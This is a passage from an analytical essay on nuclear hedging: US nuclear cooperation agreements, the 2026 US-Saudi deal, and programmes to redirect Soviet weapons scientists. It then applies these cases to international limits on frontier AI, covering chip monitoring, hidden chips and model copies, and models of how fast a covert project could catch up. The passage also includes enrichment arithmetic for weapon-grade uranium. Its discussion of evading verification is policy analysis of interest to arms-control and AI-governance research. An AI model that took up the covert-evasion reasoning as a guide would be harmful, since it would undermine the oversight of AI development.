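Taiwan made a similar binding promise in an agreement that took effect in 2014. It had less bargaining power than the Emirates because it depended on the United States for its security and had few other nuclear partners. It also gave up little, since it had no plant to close. Both agreements allow used fuel to be sent abroad for reprocessing, which deals with the waste without leaving separated plutonium at home.

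Few others have followed. Jordan would not give up the right to enrich, and its talks with Washington stalled. Vietnam stated in its 2014 agreement that it intended to buy fuel on the market, but did not accept a binding ban. The United States did not ask South Korea for such a ban in their 2015 agreement, as Kim and Hibbs explained in *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means* (2015). Saudi Arabia refused the gold standard for more than a decade, and in 2026 the United States stopped insisting on it.

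### The Saudi agreement

American and Saudi ministers signed their nuclear agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. Before the agreement permits enrichment in the kingdom, the two governments must spend two years studying whether it makes commercial sense, and then agree in writing. Any plant could at first enrich to 5 per cent uranium-235, and to 20 per cent after a second study. According to an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the agreement does not oblige the United States to transfer any fuel-cycle technology.

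One option is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and operate without giving Saudi staff direct access to the centrifuges. Urenco's centrifuges already run on similar terms in the United States and France, but those countries have nuclear weapons and little reason to seize the machines. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that the kingdom would get a bomb if Iran did. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* cites a September 2026 American intelligence assessment that Riyadh has not ruled out nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association worries that Saudi Arabia might nationalise the plant after a quarrel, or learn about the technology while licensing it.

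The cap on enrichment would offer little protection after a seizure. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 20 tonnes of fuel a year. Enriching that much uranium to 4.5 per cent takes about 125,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Producing one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400. A plant just large enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make material for about 23 weapons a year once its operators had rearranged it. The main benefit of a black box is delay, because Saudi engineers who had never worked with the machines might take a long time to rearrange them, or might break them in trying.

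The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol. Under a substitute arrangement, IAEA inspectors can visit sites of American-Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice, but they do not appear to gain a right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory. The provisions should help to detect diversion from the shared plants, but they would be much less useful against a separate secret plant like those where Iraq tried to enrich uranium before 1991.

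*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study concludes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may still pursue it after ten years, alone or with another country. These terms may be in two side letters that the administration has classified. If the report is right, the study can delay a Saudi enrichment plant but not prevent one, and a plant built without American help might have weaker safeguards than the black box.

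The administration's best argument is that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to China or Russia, which might set fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association replies that both already cooperate with the kingdom on nuclear energy and have never supplied it with enrichment technology. Russia also sells fuel for the reactors it builds, so it has a commercial reason not to share enrichment technology. Still, even if Washington refuses, Saudi Arabia has the right under the NPT to build an enrichment plant with anyone willing to help.

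The agreement will take effect after 14 December 2026 unless both houses of Congress pass a resolution to block it, which Trump could veto. WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that congressional aides expected a close Senate vote but doubted that opponents could override a veto. Trump has also said that Saudi Arabia must first recognise Israel, a condition that is not in the agreement. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the deal will come into force but argues that the next Congress, with its Democratic majorities, could still make it hard to carry out.

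### What American support for South Korea does to the rule

The gold standard has bound only two governments. It reflected a broader American rule against enrichment or reprocessing in countries that had not already started. Kim and Hibbs report that in 2015 the US government feared other partners would ask to enrich if it let South Korea do so, not that South Korea would build a bomb. Japan could reprocess partly because it had been doing so since 1977.

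The rule therefore treated a country better if it had built a plant before the United States objected. Iran benefited in the same way in 2015, when the six powers negotiating with it concluded that no deal was possible unless Iran kept some enrichment. A government that noticed this would have a reason to build a plant early, even a small one it did not yet need.

The United States gave up the rule for a country that had no plant when it supported South Korean enrichment in November 2025. It could have replaced the rule with a narrower one, consenting to enrichment only in countries that, like South Korea, have a large reactor fleet and apply the Additional Protocol. But eight months later it offered a route to enrichment to Saudi Arabia, which meets neither condition, and that made the narrower rule very hard to defend.

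The Emirates have the strongest complaint. They have four reactors and have accepted the Additional Protocol, yet they are still bound not to enrich, while Saudi Arabia held out and obtained better terms. They could use their clause to reopen the agreement. The effect on Iran may be worse. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation specialist at Harvard, told NPR that Iran was less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to. The Arms Control Association adds that Trump has suggested a suspension of Iranian enrichment for 15 to 20 years, which Iran would find harder to accept if Saudi Arabia might soon be running centrifuges.

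The two exceptions would also produce different kinds of latent capability. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States does not intend to give South Korea any enrichment technology, so South Korea would have to develop its own centrifuges or find another supplier. Developing them would give it engineers who could design and build more, whereas a black-box plant would leave Saudi Arabia with a building it could not run. South Korea's stricter safeguards make cheating easier to detect, but they would not lengthen its breakout time once it had a working plant.

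### States that already had the means

Promises and fuel guarantees lengthen breakout time most when a state has no enrichment plant. If the United Arab Emirates broke its promise not to enrich, it would still have to acquire or develop centrifuges and learn to run them, which would probably take years. A fuel guarantee does not lengthen the breakout time of a state that accepts the fuel and keeps its own centrifuges.

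No state is known to have closed a working enrichment plant in return for access to a fuel bank, a share in a foreign plant or a nuclear trade agreement. Japan and Brazil have kept theirs. South Africa closed its plants for other reasons. Iran has come closest with its reported offer of February 2026, but it wanted a pause followed by a consortium, and some enrichment at home throughout.

Taiwan is the only former hedger that has accepted the gold standard, and the legal text was probably not decisive. Taiwan had broken a similar promise made in 1977, and by 2014 its research reactor had been closed for 26 years.

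South Korea and North Korea declared in 1992 that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing facilities. North Korea broke the declaration on a large scale. South Korea built no plant, but its scientists still carried out laser enrichment experiments in 2000. These came to light largely through the Additional Protocol, which the Saudi agreement leaves out.

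## Weapons scientists and the programmes to redirect them

Fuel banks and promises not to enrich do not address the people who already know how to make a weapon. An IAEA inspector can seal a cask of used fuel and check the seal a year later, but has no equivalent for an engineer who has spent ten years shaping explosives. No state has to declare what its scientists know. A scientist can also teach a colleague without losing the skill, so outsiders cannot be sure how many people have it. A limit on AI would face the same difficulty with AI researchers. The American experts who visited Taiwan's INER in 1979 apparently missed Chang Hsien-yi's work on weapon design.

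But skills fade when nobody uses them, which makes a team of designers a less durable reserve than a stock of plutonium.

### What designers learn by practice

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building a bomb requires tacit knowledge as well as written information. Designers learn this knowledge from practice and from each other, and cannot fully put it into words. If design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people who had this knowledge would die without passing it on. Their successors could still build a weapon, but they would have to reinvent much of it.

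MacKenzie gives the historical evidence in *Knowing Machines*. In 1942 the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, because physicists thought that designing a bomb would be easy once they had the fissile material. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original took. Britain took five years, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Its engineers never found a way to stop the explosive charges shrinking unevenly as they set, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

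These years don't measure design skill alone, since both countries also had to build an industry to make plutonium. The early record of the Livermore laboratory in California is a better measure. Livermore could draw on American stocks of bomb material and, as Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, on everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests in 1953 failed badly. It was also trying out a new material, so inexperience was not the only cause.

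MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models could not replace judgement, which they had learned by working beside older colleagues and watching tests. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and the United States had only about 50 good designers even at the height of the Cold War. Designers who wanted to keep testing had a reason to insist on the need for judgement, but the few who favoured a test ban did not deny it.

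### Whether computers and published science shorten the work

Much of what the Manhattan Project had to discover is now in textbooks, and a government can buy machines for work that people once did by hand. Dennis draws a comparison with a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for a technician with "golden hands" but is now done by a machine any laboratory can buy. By the mid-1990s a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s was neither expensive nor hard to get. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes Livermore's "Nth Country Experiment" of the 1960s, which tested whether three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design a bomb using only unclassified sources. They did, though they did not have to build it.

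MacKenzie replies with the case of Iraq, which had bought vacuum furnaces, a press for explosive charges, high-speed cameras and relevant software before 1991. Its scientists produced at least five bomb designs, each better than the last, but none was practical. Their intended core was so close to a chain reaction that a fire or a knock might have set it off. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Iraq Survey Group dates the formal weapons programme to 1987, which gave the designers less than four years, about as long as the Soviet team needed with a stolen design and Stalin's full support.

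The easiest conclusion to defend is Dennis's own, that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not stop. An experienced team therefore shortens breakout time, though, as MacKenzie argues, nobody can say by how many months, because the time also depends on money, urgency and equipment.

People can also keep some of these skills in lawful jobs, so a new job does not necessarily make a weapons scientist less useful to a weapons programme. Reactor designers study how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium, as bomb designers must. Engineers who make armour-piercing charges learn to shape a blast wave, a skill central to designing a plutonium bomb. Japan's and Brazil's reactor engineers therefore stay partly in practice, and so did the South Korean bomb designers whom the ADD moved to conventional explosives after 1976.

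### The programmes and how they chose projects

The main attempts to redirect weapons scientists began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Russian state funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

| Programme | Started | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), Moscow | Agreed in 1992 | Grants for civilian research, from the United States and other governments |
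| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), Kyiv | 1993 | The same, mainly for Ukraine and some of its neighbours |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), US Energy Department | 1994 | Projects with American laboratories and companies, meant to lead to permanent jobs |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative, US Energy Department | 1998 | Jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities, and help in shrinking its weapons complex |
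| American programmes in Iraq and Libya | 2004 | Work for former weapons staff |

The Energy Department's partnerships are the best documented because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined them in detail. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes how projects were approved. An American national laboratory usually proposed a project and rated each participant as having direct, indirect or no experience with weapons of mass destruction. An inter-laboratory board reviewed the proposal, and the Energy Department consulted other agencies before deciding. In later projects, an American company also had to match the government's contribution in cash, staff time or equipment.

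At least 65 per cent of a project's funding had to go to the scientists and institutes abroad. Each participant declared any weapons experience, and the institute's director and the responsible ministry certified the declaration. The money was then supposed to go straight into the scientist's own bank account, but scientists told GAO that they regularly waited between three months and a year for it.

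By early 2008 the Energy Department had spent $309 million through IPP and claimed to have engaged about 16,700 weapons scientists, according to Physics Today's *DOE aid to Russian weapons scientists said to abet Iran*. In the projects for which GAO had full records, 6,453 people shared $25.1 million, an average of just under $4,000 each. The Nuclear Cities Initiative had closed in September 2006, when its underlying agreement with Russia expired.

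The later efforts were much smaller. In Iraq, American officials had identified about 400 to 500 relevant people by August 2004. Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* cites a State Department official who said the programmes had engaged the "overwhelming majority" of them. In Libya, 97 per cent of the Energy Department's spending up to May 2007 went to American laboratories for managing and overseeing projects, which left very little for Libyan scientists.

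### The survey of Russian scientists

For a decade nobody had good evidence that the grants made any difference. Ball and Gerber (2005) supplied the first systematic test in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They surveyed physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes, 602 in all according to a companion paper, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied unsuccessfully, and 38 per cent had never applied.

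The survey found that 21 per cent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria to work. Ball gave the comparison that mattered most for the programmes in a 2004 lecture, which the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises. Among those who had received a Western grant 12 per cent were willing to go, against 25 per cent of those who had not. (The two groups were the same size, so these rates should average 18 or 19 per cent. The published figures may rest on slightly different sets of respondents.)

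A gap of 13 points is too large to put down to chance in a sample of this size. If the grants caused the whole gap, they stopped one scientist from considering such a move for about every eight grants awarded. But they may not have caused all of it, because scientists with good contacts in the West were more likely to win a grant and also had better options than North Korea. Unsuccessful applicants would make a fairer comparison group, but there were only about 70.

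More seriously, the survey missed the people who had designed Russia's nuclear weapons, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. Respondents with a background in weapons research were as willing to move as the rest, which is some reason to think the result would also hold for the weapons designers. The State Department's ISTC programme, whose work was being evaluated, paid for the study.

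Saying that one would consider a job in Iran is also very different from taking one. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Either the grants worked or the danger was smaller than governments had feared, and the survey cannot show which. The small numbers are only partly reassuring, because a single scientist can do serious damage, as Klaus Fuchs did when he passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

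Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating, by teaching foreigners at home, and grants to professors would not have prevented this. Parrish and Robinson (2000) noted that foreigners were increasingly coming to Russia and its neighbours to train. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on grounds of national security.

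### What GAO found when it counted the scientists

In GAO's sample, 54 per cent of the people had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received 40 per cent of the money. The Energy Department required at least 60 per cent of the staff on each project to have such experience from before 1991. Of the 97 projects with full records, 58 did not meet this requirement. A project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine was approved with a list of 18 people but paid 24, only five of whom were on that list.

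The department's count of 2,790 permanent jobs was no more reliable, because it was based on reports from companies and institutes. The count included 350 jobs credited to one Russian institute, but officials there told GAO that they had employed 160 people, mostly part-time.

GAO's figure of 54 per cent probably overstates the waste a little. Some scientists may have hidden their past, since the Russian government refused to supply their résumés and some American laboratory staff believed that Russian law forbade them to ask. GAO also chose its projects by judgement, not at random. But 972 people in the same sample were born in 1970 or later and could hardly have worked on Soviet weapons, and the age records do not depend on what scientists disclosed about their past.

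### Redirecting a team or preserving it

Officials at ten of the 22 institutes GAO visited said that American money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which GAO thought contrary to the programme's purpose. Managers at Livermore defended paying younger scientists by saying that weapons expertise can pass from one generation to the next. That is true, but it also counts against the payments, because according to MacKenzie and Spinardi these skills die out only when nobody new learns them. A grant that keeps a laboratory open and brings in graduates may therefore help the skills survive.

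Employing weapons scientists reduces the risk that they will leave, but it also increases the chance that the team will still exist when a government wants it. The two policies could look much alike from outside, although the Americans wanted to stop scientists from leaving and Saddam Hussein probably wanted to keep his nuclear team together.

Russia kept its arsenal lawfully, so a surviving design team there added little to what it could already do, and the main danger was that knowledge would leak abroad. The restrictions Congress imposed after 1999, as GAO describes them, barred payments to people still working on chemical or biological weapons but did not mention those still working on nuclear ones. In a state that has given up weapons under pressure, however, scientists who stay at home and stay together are its latent capability, and a programme copied from the one in Russia could pay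 to maintain it.

The kind of work weapons scientists do in their new jobs is a better guide than the number employed to whether a programme is redirecting their skills or preserving them. A bomb designer's weapons skills will decline on a boiler project but not in shock-wave research. It also matters whether the group stays together, because the early bomb programmes needed large staffs with very different skills, and the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said they exercised judgement collectively. Fifty scientists in one institute are a much greater reserve of weapons expertise than the same 50 spread across 30 companies. New recruits to an old weapons team suggest preservation, as do orders forbidding scientists to leave. To find out whether redirection had worked, programme staff would have to trace former grantees ten years later and see where they worked and with whom.

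Scattering a team carries its own risk, since scientists who have left an institute are harder to track and may be short of money. In Iraq the risk looked tolerable. Kerr reports that American investigators in 2005 thought the number of people of concern was small and shrinking as their skills deteriorated, and knew of no foreign government that had recruited one. They added that "one or two individuals with the right skills" could still make a difference to a weapons programme. For most former weapons staff, ordinary jobs in unrelated industries seem the better choice, with closer attention to the few who understand the whole design. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise counts the loss of tacit knowledge as part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

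### After Russia left

Russian officials had lost interest well before the programmes ended. One told GAO in 2007 that IPP was no longer relevant because the economy was strong and the country's scientists no longer posed a risk. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that could pay salaries regularly and find other funds, but the Energy Department was still running 35 projects at 17 institutes that had graduated.

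In 2010 Russia announced that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), and by 2015 the centre had moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan. It could no longer pay scientists at Russia's weapons institutes, which had been its main purpose.

The Ukrainian centre stayed in Kyiv and took on other work. In September 2025 it was training medical staff in Azerbaijan to handle chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies, with European Union money. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the centre and 65 other international organisations (Euromaidan Press, *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists*, 2026). Anyone who was 30 when the Soviet Union collapsed is now about 65, so most of the people the programmes aimed to employ have retired or soon will. The programmes' records were never designed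 to track whether these scientists trained successors.

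## What a state would still hold under a limit on AI, and how fast it could resume

There is no binding agreement to halt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Researchers therefore cannot use archives or defectors to learn what a state kept under one, as they have for Iraq and Taiwan. The evidence consists of draft agreements and mathematical models, and most of the numbers in them are judgements, often made by people who favour some kind of limit.

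A state that accepted a limit would still have compute (chips and data centres), algorithms, trained models and skilled people. Together these are its latent AI capability. An outside power could take away some of it much more easily than the rest:

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can a treaty remove it? | Does it fade? | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly | Yes, by moving or destroying them | Slowly, as newer chips overtake them | Centrifuges |
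| Algorithms | No | No, once people know them | No | Bomb designs |
| Trained models | Only the copies they can find | Only if nobody has hidden a copy | No | None close |
| People | Roughly | No, though they can change jobs | Yes, without practice | Weapons designers |

### Two proposals for a limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

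The draft would ban new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

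In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks governments should do. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe its aim as roughly a decade of slower, more open development instead of a race.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes how the plan would work. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. AI would keep improving under a ceiling that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to build superintelligence safely, perhaps by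 2040.

Neither proposal would get rid of the chips. MIRI's draft would let them keep running existing models. Plan A would greatly increase their number. It argues that adding compute is a safer way to improve AI than finding better algorithms, because inspectors can monitor data centres and algorithms can leak.

### Chips

Chips are the easiest part of latent AI capability to control. Frontier training needs thousands of them, and only a few companies design or make them. A large data centre is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

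Like an enrichment plant, a data centre can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment, because the chips that run a model for customers can also train a new one. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips.

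They also admit that leaving the chips in place makes breakout time short. If governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, they think a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because it would also end the safe uses of existing AI. Taiwan resumed secret nuclear work after 1977, while it still had a reactor, which is a reason to worry about leaving the chips in place.

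Some chips would escape any search. Plan A estimates that governments could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, and assumes that a rival would hide the remaining 1.5 per cent. One member of the team estimated separately that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. Both figures are judgements. The 1.5 per cent covers all the chips that investigators would fail to trace, while the 0.5 per cent covers the computing power that a single secret project could gather.

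Plan A's scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s in the world at the start of 2029, so even 0.5 per cent of them would be a million. Plan A nonetheless calculates that a hidden project would have so little compute compared with the legal ones that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

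Inspectors would also have to account for a larger share of chips as the total grew. To rule out a hidden stock of a million chips, they would have to account for 99.5 per cent of a total of 200 million, or 99.95 per cent of two billion.

### Algorithms

Inspectors cannot count algorithms, and a government that promised to give one up would still know it. The same is true of bomb designs. But a better bomb design does little to help a state get plutonium or enriched uranium, while a better algorithm reduces the compute the state needs.

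Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval under their draft, could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. Progress also comes in jumps. The same research attributes a sevenfold saving to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a treaty body might get no warning of another such advance.

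For this reason MIRI's draft restricts research, although Scher and colleagues think such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Plan A does nearly the opposite. Companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, so each side could see what the other knew. Governments would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. But *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that this would build up a reserve of powerful methods known to everyone but unused. A state that broke the agreement could adopt them almost at once. One of Plan A's writers estimates that full publication would pass about 38 per cent of progress in AI capabilities to a hidden project,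 compared with 7 per cent if researchers and auditors worked in long-term isolation.

In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted penalties for spreading new methods, because researchers might find one efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader argued that secrecy would not stop governments from using such a method. If American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of it, and either could use it in secret.

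How much this matters depends on what share of new algorithms work only with huge amounts of compute. A third reader guessed about 90 per cent. If that is roughly right, controlling the chips also limits what a state can do with most of its algorithms.

### Trained models and the people who make them

A trained model is a file of numbers, so a government could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Inspectors can weigh the uranium from a dismantled bomb and compare it with the records of the plant that enriched it, but they have no similar check for a deleted file. The hidden copy needs chips to run on, so it is most useful to a state that has kept its data centres.

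Some models already exceed MIRI's limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download them. The draft would let people keep using such models because it bans only new training. Scher and colleagues think this would work if the halt came soon enough. Once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control the everyday use of chips too.

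Plan A would pause after that point, when models could already do the work of top researchers. A state that then left the agreement could run as many copies of its best AI researcher as its chips allowed, without having to reassemble a laboratory. The copies would not retire or get out of practice. No nuclear programme has had anything like this, and it makes Plan A's late pause riskier than an early one if the agreement fails.

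Human researchers are closer to the nuclear case. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. That is many more than the few hundred people American officials identified in Iraq. AI researchers' tacit knowledge would fade if they stopped working, but MIRI's draft allows medium-sized training runs and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which would keep some of them in practice, as power reactors do for Japan's nuclear engineers. Under Plan A, most of them could continue their work.

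### Why the time to catch up falls during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how quickly a state could resume AI development. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both pause, and then the follower secretly starts again. The catch-up time, a kind of breakout time, is how long the follower takes to reach the point where the leader stopped.

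The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. In the simplest version of the model, where research speed is constant, the formula is:

catch-up time = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)

Here *G* is the gap, *d* is the share of it that copying closes each month, and *a* is the distance the follower's own research covers each month. Suppose the gap is 100 points. A follower that has kept pace six months behind must cover about 16.7 points a month, about 13.3 from copying and 3.4 from its own research. After the leader stops, copying supplies 6.6 points a month when half the gap is left and almost nothing when the gap is nearly closed. The follower therefore takes about 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

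Gan inferred this split from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up, by working out how much copying they imply. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and think an American pause would give the United States only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so it quadruples each year. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles each year. In the simple version of the model, a follower that resumed after one year would cover 6.8 points a month through its own research and catch up in about 8.2 months. After two years, it would cover 13.5 points a month and need about 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research along the way, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. The leader has exactly the same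 lead as on the first day, but less than half as long to respond.

The follower would also need a smaller share of its chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, shows that a laboratory starting a year late could repeat the same research path with an eighth of its compute, rather than the half it would have needed at the start.

### The critical month

To find when the catch-up time becomes too short, Gan gives each country the same values for four outcomes. A country gets 3.2 if it breaks out and the rival does not respond, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances. Each country therefore gets 1.5 more if both pause than if both race, but it would get another 0.7 if it broke out and the rival did not respond.

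If inspectors detect cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing, an outcome worth 1.0 to the cheater. Cheating that is not detected in time is worth 3.2. With a 32 per cent chance of timely detection, cheating is worth on average 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Inspectors therefore need only about a one in three chance of detecting a secret programme before it catches up. As the catch-up time falls, they have to work faster to keep that chance, which costs more.

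Each country gains 1.5 from the pause, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys inspectors who would take 18 months on average to find a secret programme and have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within 6.89 months. If the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months, monitoring good enough to deter it costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average detection time needed to deter cheating (months) | Will both countries pay for it? |
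|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than accept the inspections needed to deter it.

The date is illustrative, because Gan chose the values and the price of monitoring without evidence for either. If the price were halved, the date would move to month 31.8, and if it were doubled, the agreement could never start. If the leader needed two months to restart, the date would be month 10.9. If a follower were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the assumed price.

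Deterrence in this sense is also a low standard. A country that cheated would still escape detection for long enough about two times in three, and a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to be decisive would probably want much better odds of catching a cheater. On the other hand, Gan treats passing the paused leader as a strategic victory, which it may not be. In his calibration, a follower that overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause still reaches top-expert AI after the leader does, if the leader restarts on schedule.

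The rate of compute growth behind Gan's table may also be too high for a pause. The companion paper cites research showing that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, but companies were competing throughout that period. Plan A projects that growth will slow to one doubling every one to three years after 2034, about when its pause would begin. The catch-up time would then fall much more slowly than in Gan's table, or not at all if compute stopped growing.

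### How much faster a later race would run

Under Plan A, compute would at first grow faster than Gan assumes, then slow down. Forethought uses the plan's figures to estimate that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement failed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 25 times faster than without the plan, so one that would have lasted a year would take two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster and take about a day.

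These figures are the product of several uncertain judgements. The plan's range of growth rates for the later 2030s would put the speed-up in 2040 at about 240 to 1,600 times. Gan's square-root assumption would reduce it to about 100 times, which would still compress a year into less than four days.

The added speed matters most if the world would otherwise have been fairly safe. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion was almost certain to kill everyone anyway, a faster one makes little difference. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could make one possible by supplying those chips. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one.

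Plan A estimates about a 50 per cent chance that its agreement would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. One of its writers gives about a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement or is on course to, and considers breakdown the more neglected danger. A constant risk of about 7 per cent a year would produce the 50 per cent figure, but the later years would be much more dangerous because there would be so many more chips.

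The plan deals with this by making the newer compute easy to destroy if the agreement fails. Each country would also keep a reserve in "cold storage" in proportion to what it had before the agreement, with 80 per cent held by the United States, 8 per cent by China and 12 per cent by everyone else. The agreement would thus give each side a hedge of known size. US consent for Japan to reprocess spent fuel is a distant parallel, though Washington did not offer it as a way to preserve a weapons option.

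Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of halting chip production and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Hidden projects could steal algorithms more easily than acquire chips, and systems developed this way might be harder to understand. But a government that stopped building data centres could resume later, whereas one that had built them would be very reluctant to destroy them, much as Japan and Brazil have kept their enrichment plants.

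## Would pressure make states hedge on AI, and could the hedge be limited?

No state has yet accepted a binding limit on frontier AI, so no state can be hedging against one. The nuclear cases suggest that a government would hedge if a stronger state forced a limit on it, it still wanted the technology, and it could present the equipment as civilian. All three conditions could hold for a country like South Korea, but they are much less likely to hold for the United States and China, because neither could easily force a limit on the other.

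### The United States and China

South Korea gave way in 1976 because it could not replace American loans, reactors and troops. The United States and China do not depend on each other in that way, though each could badly damage the other. American allies dominate chip manufacturing. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 per cent, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. China leads in rare earths, batteries and industrial robots, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths.

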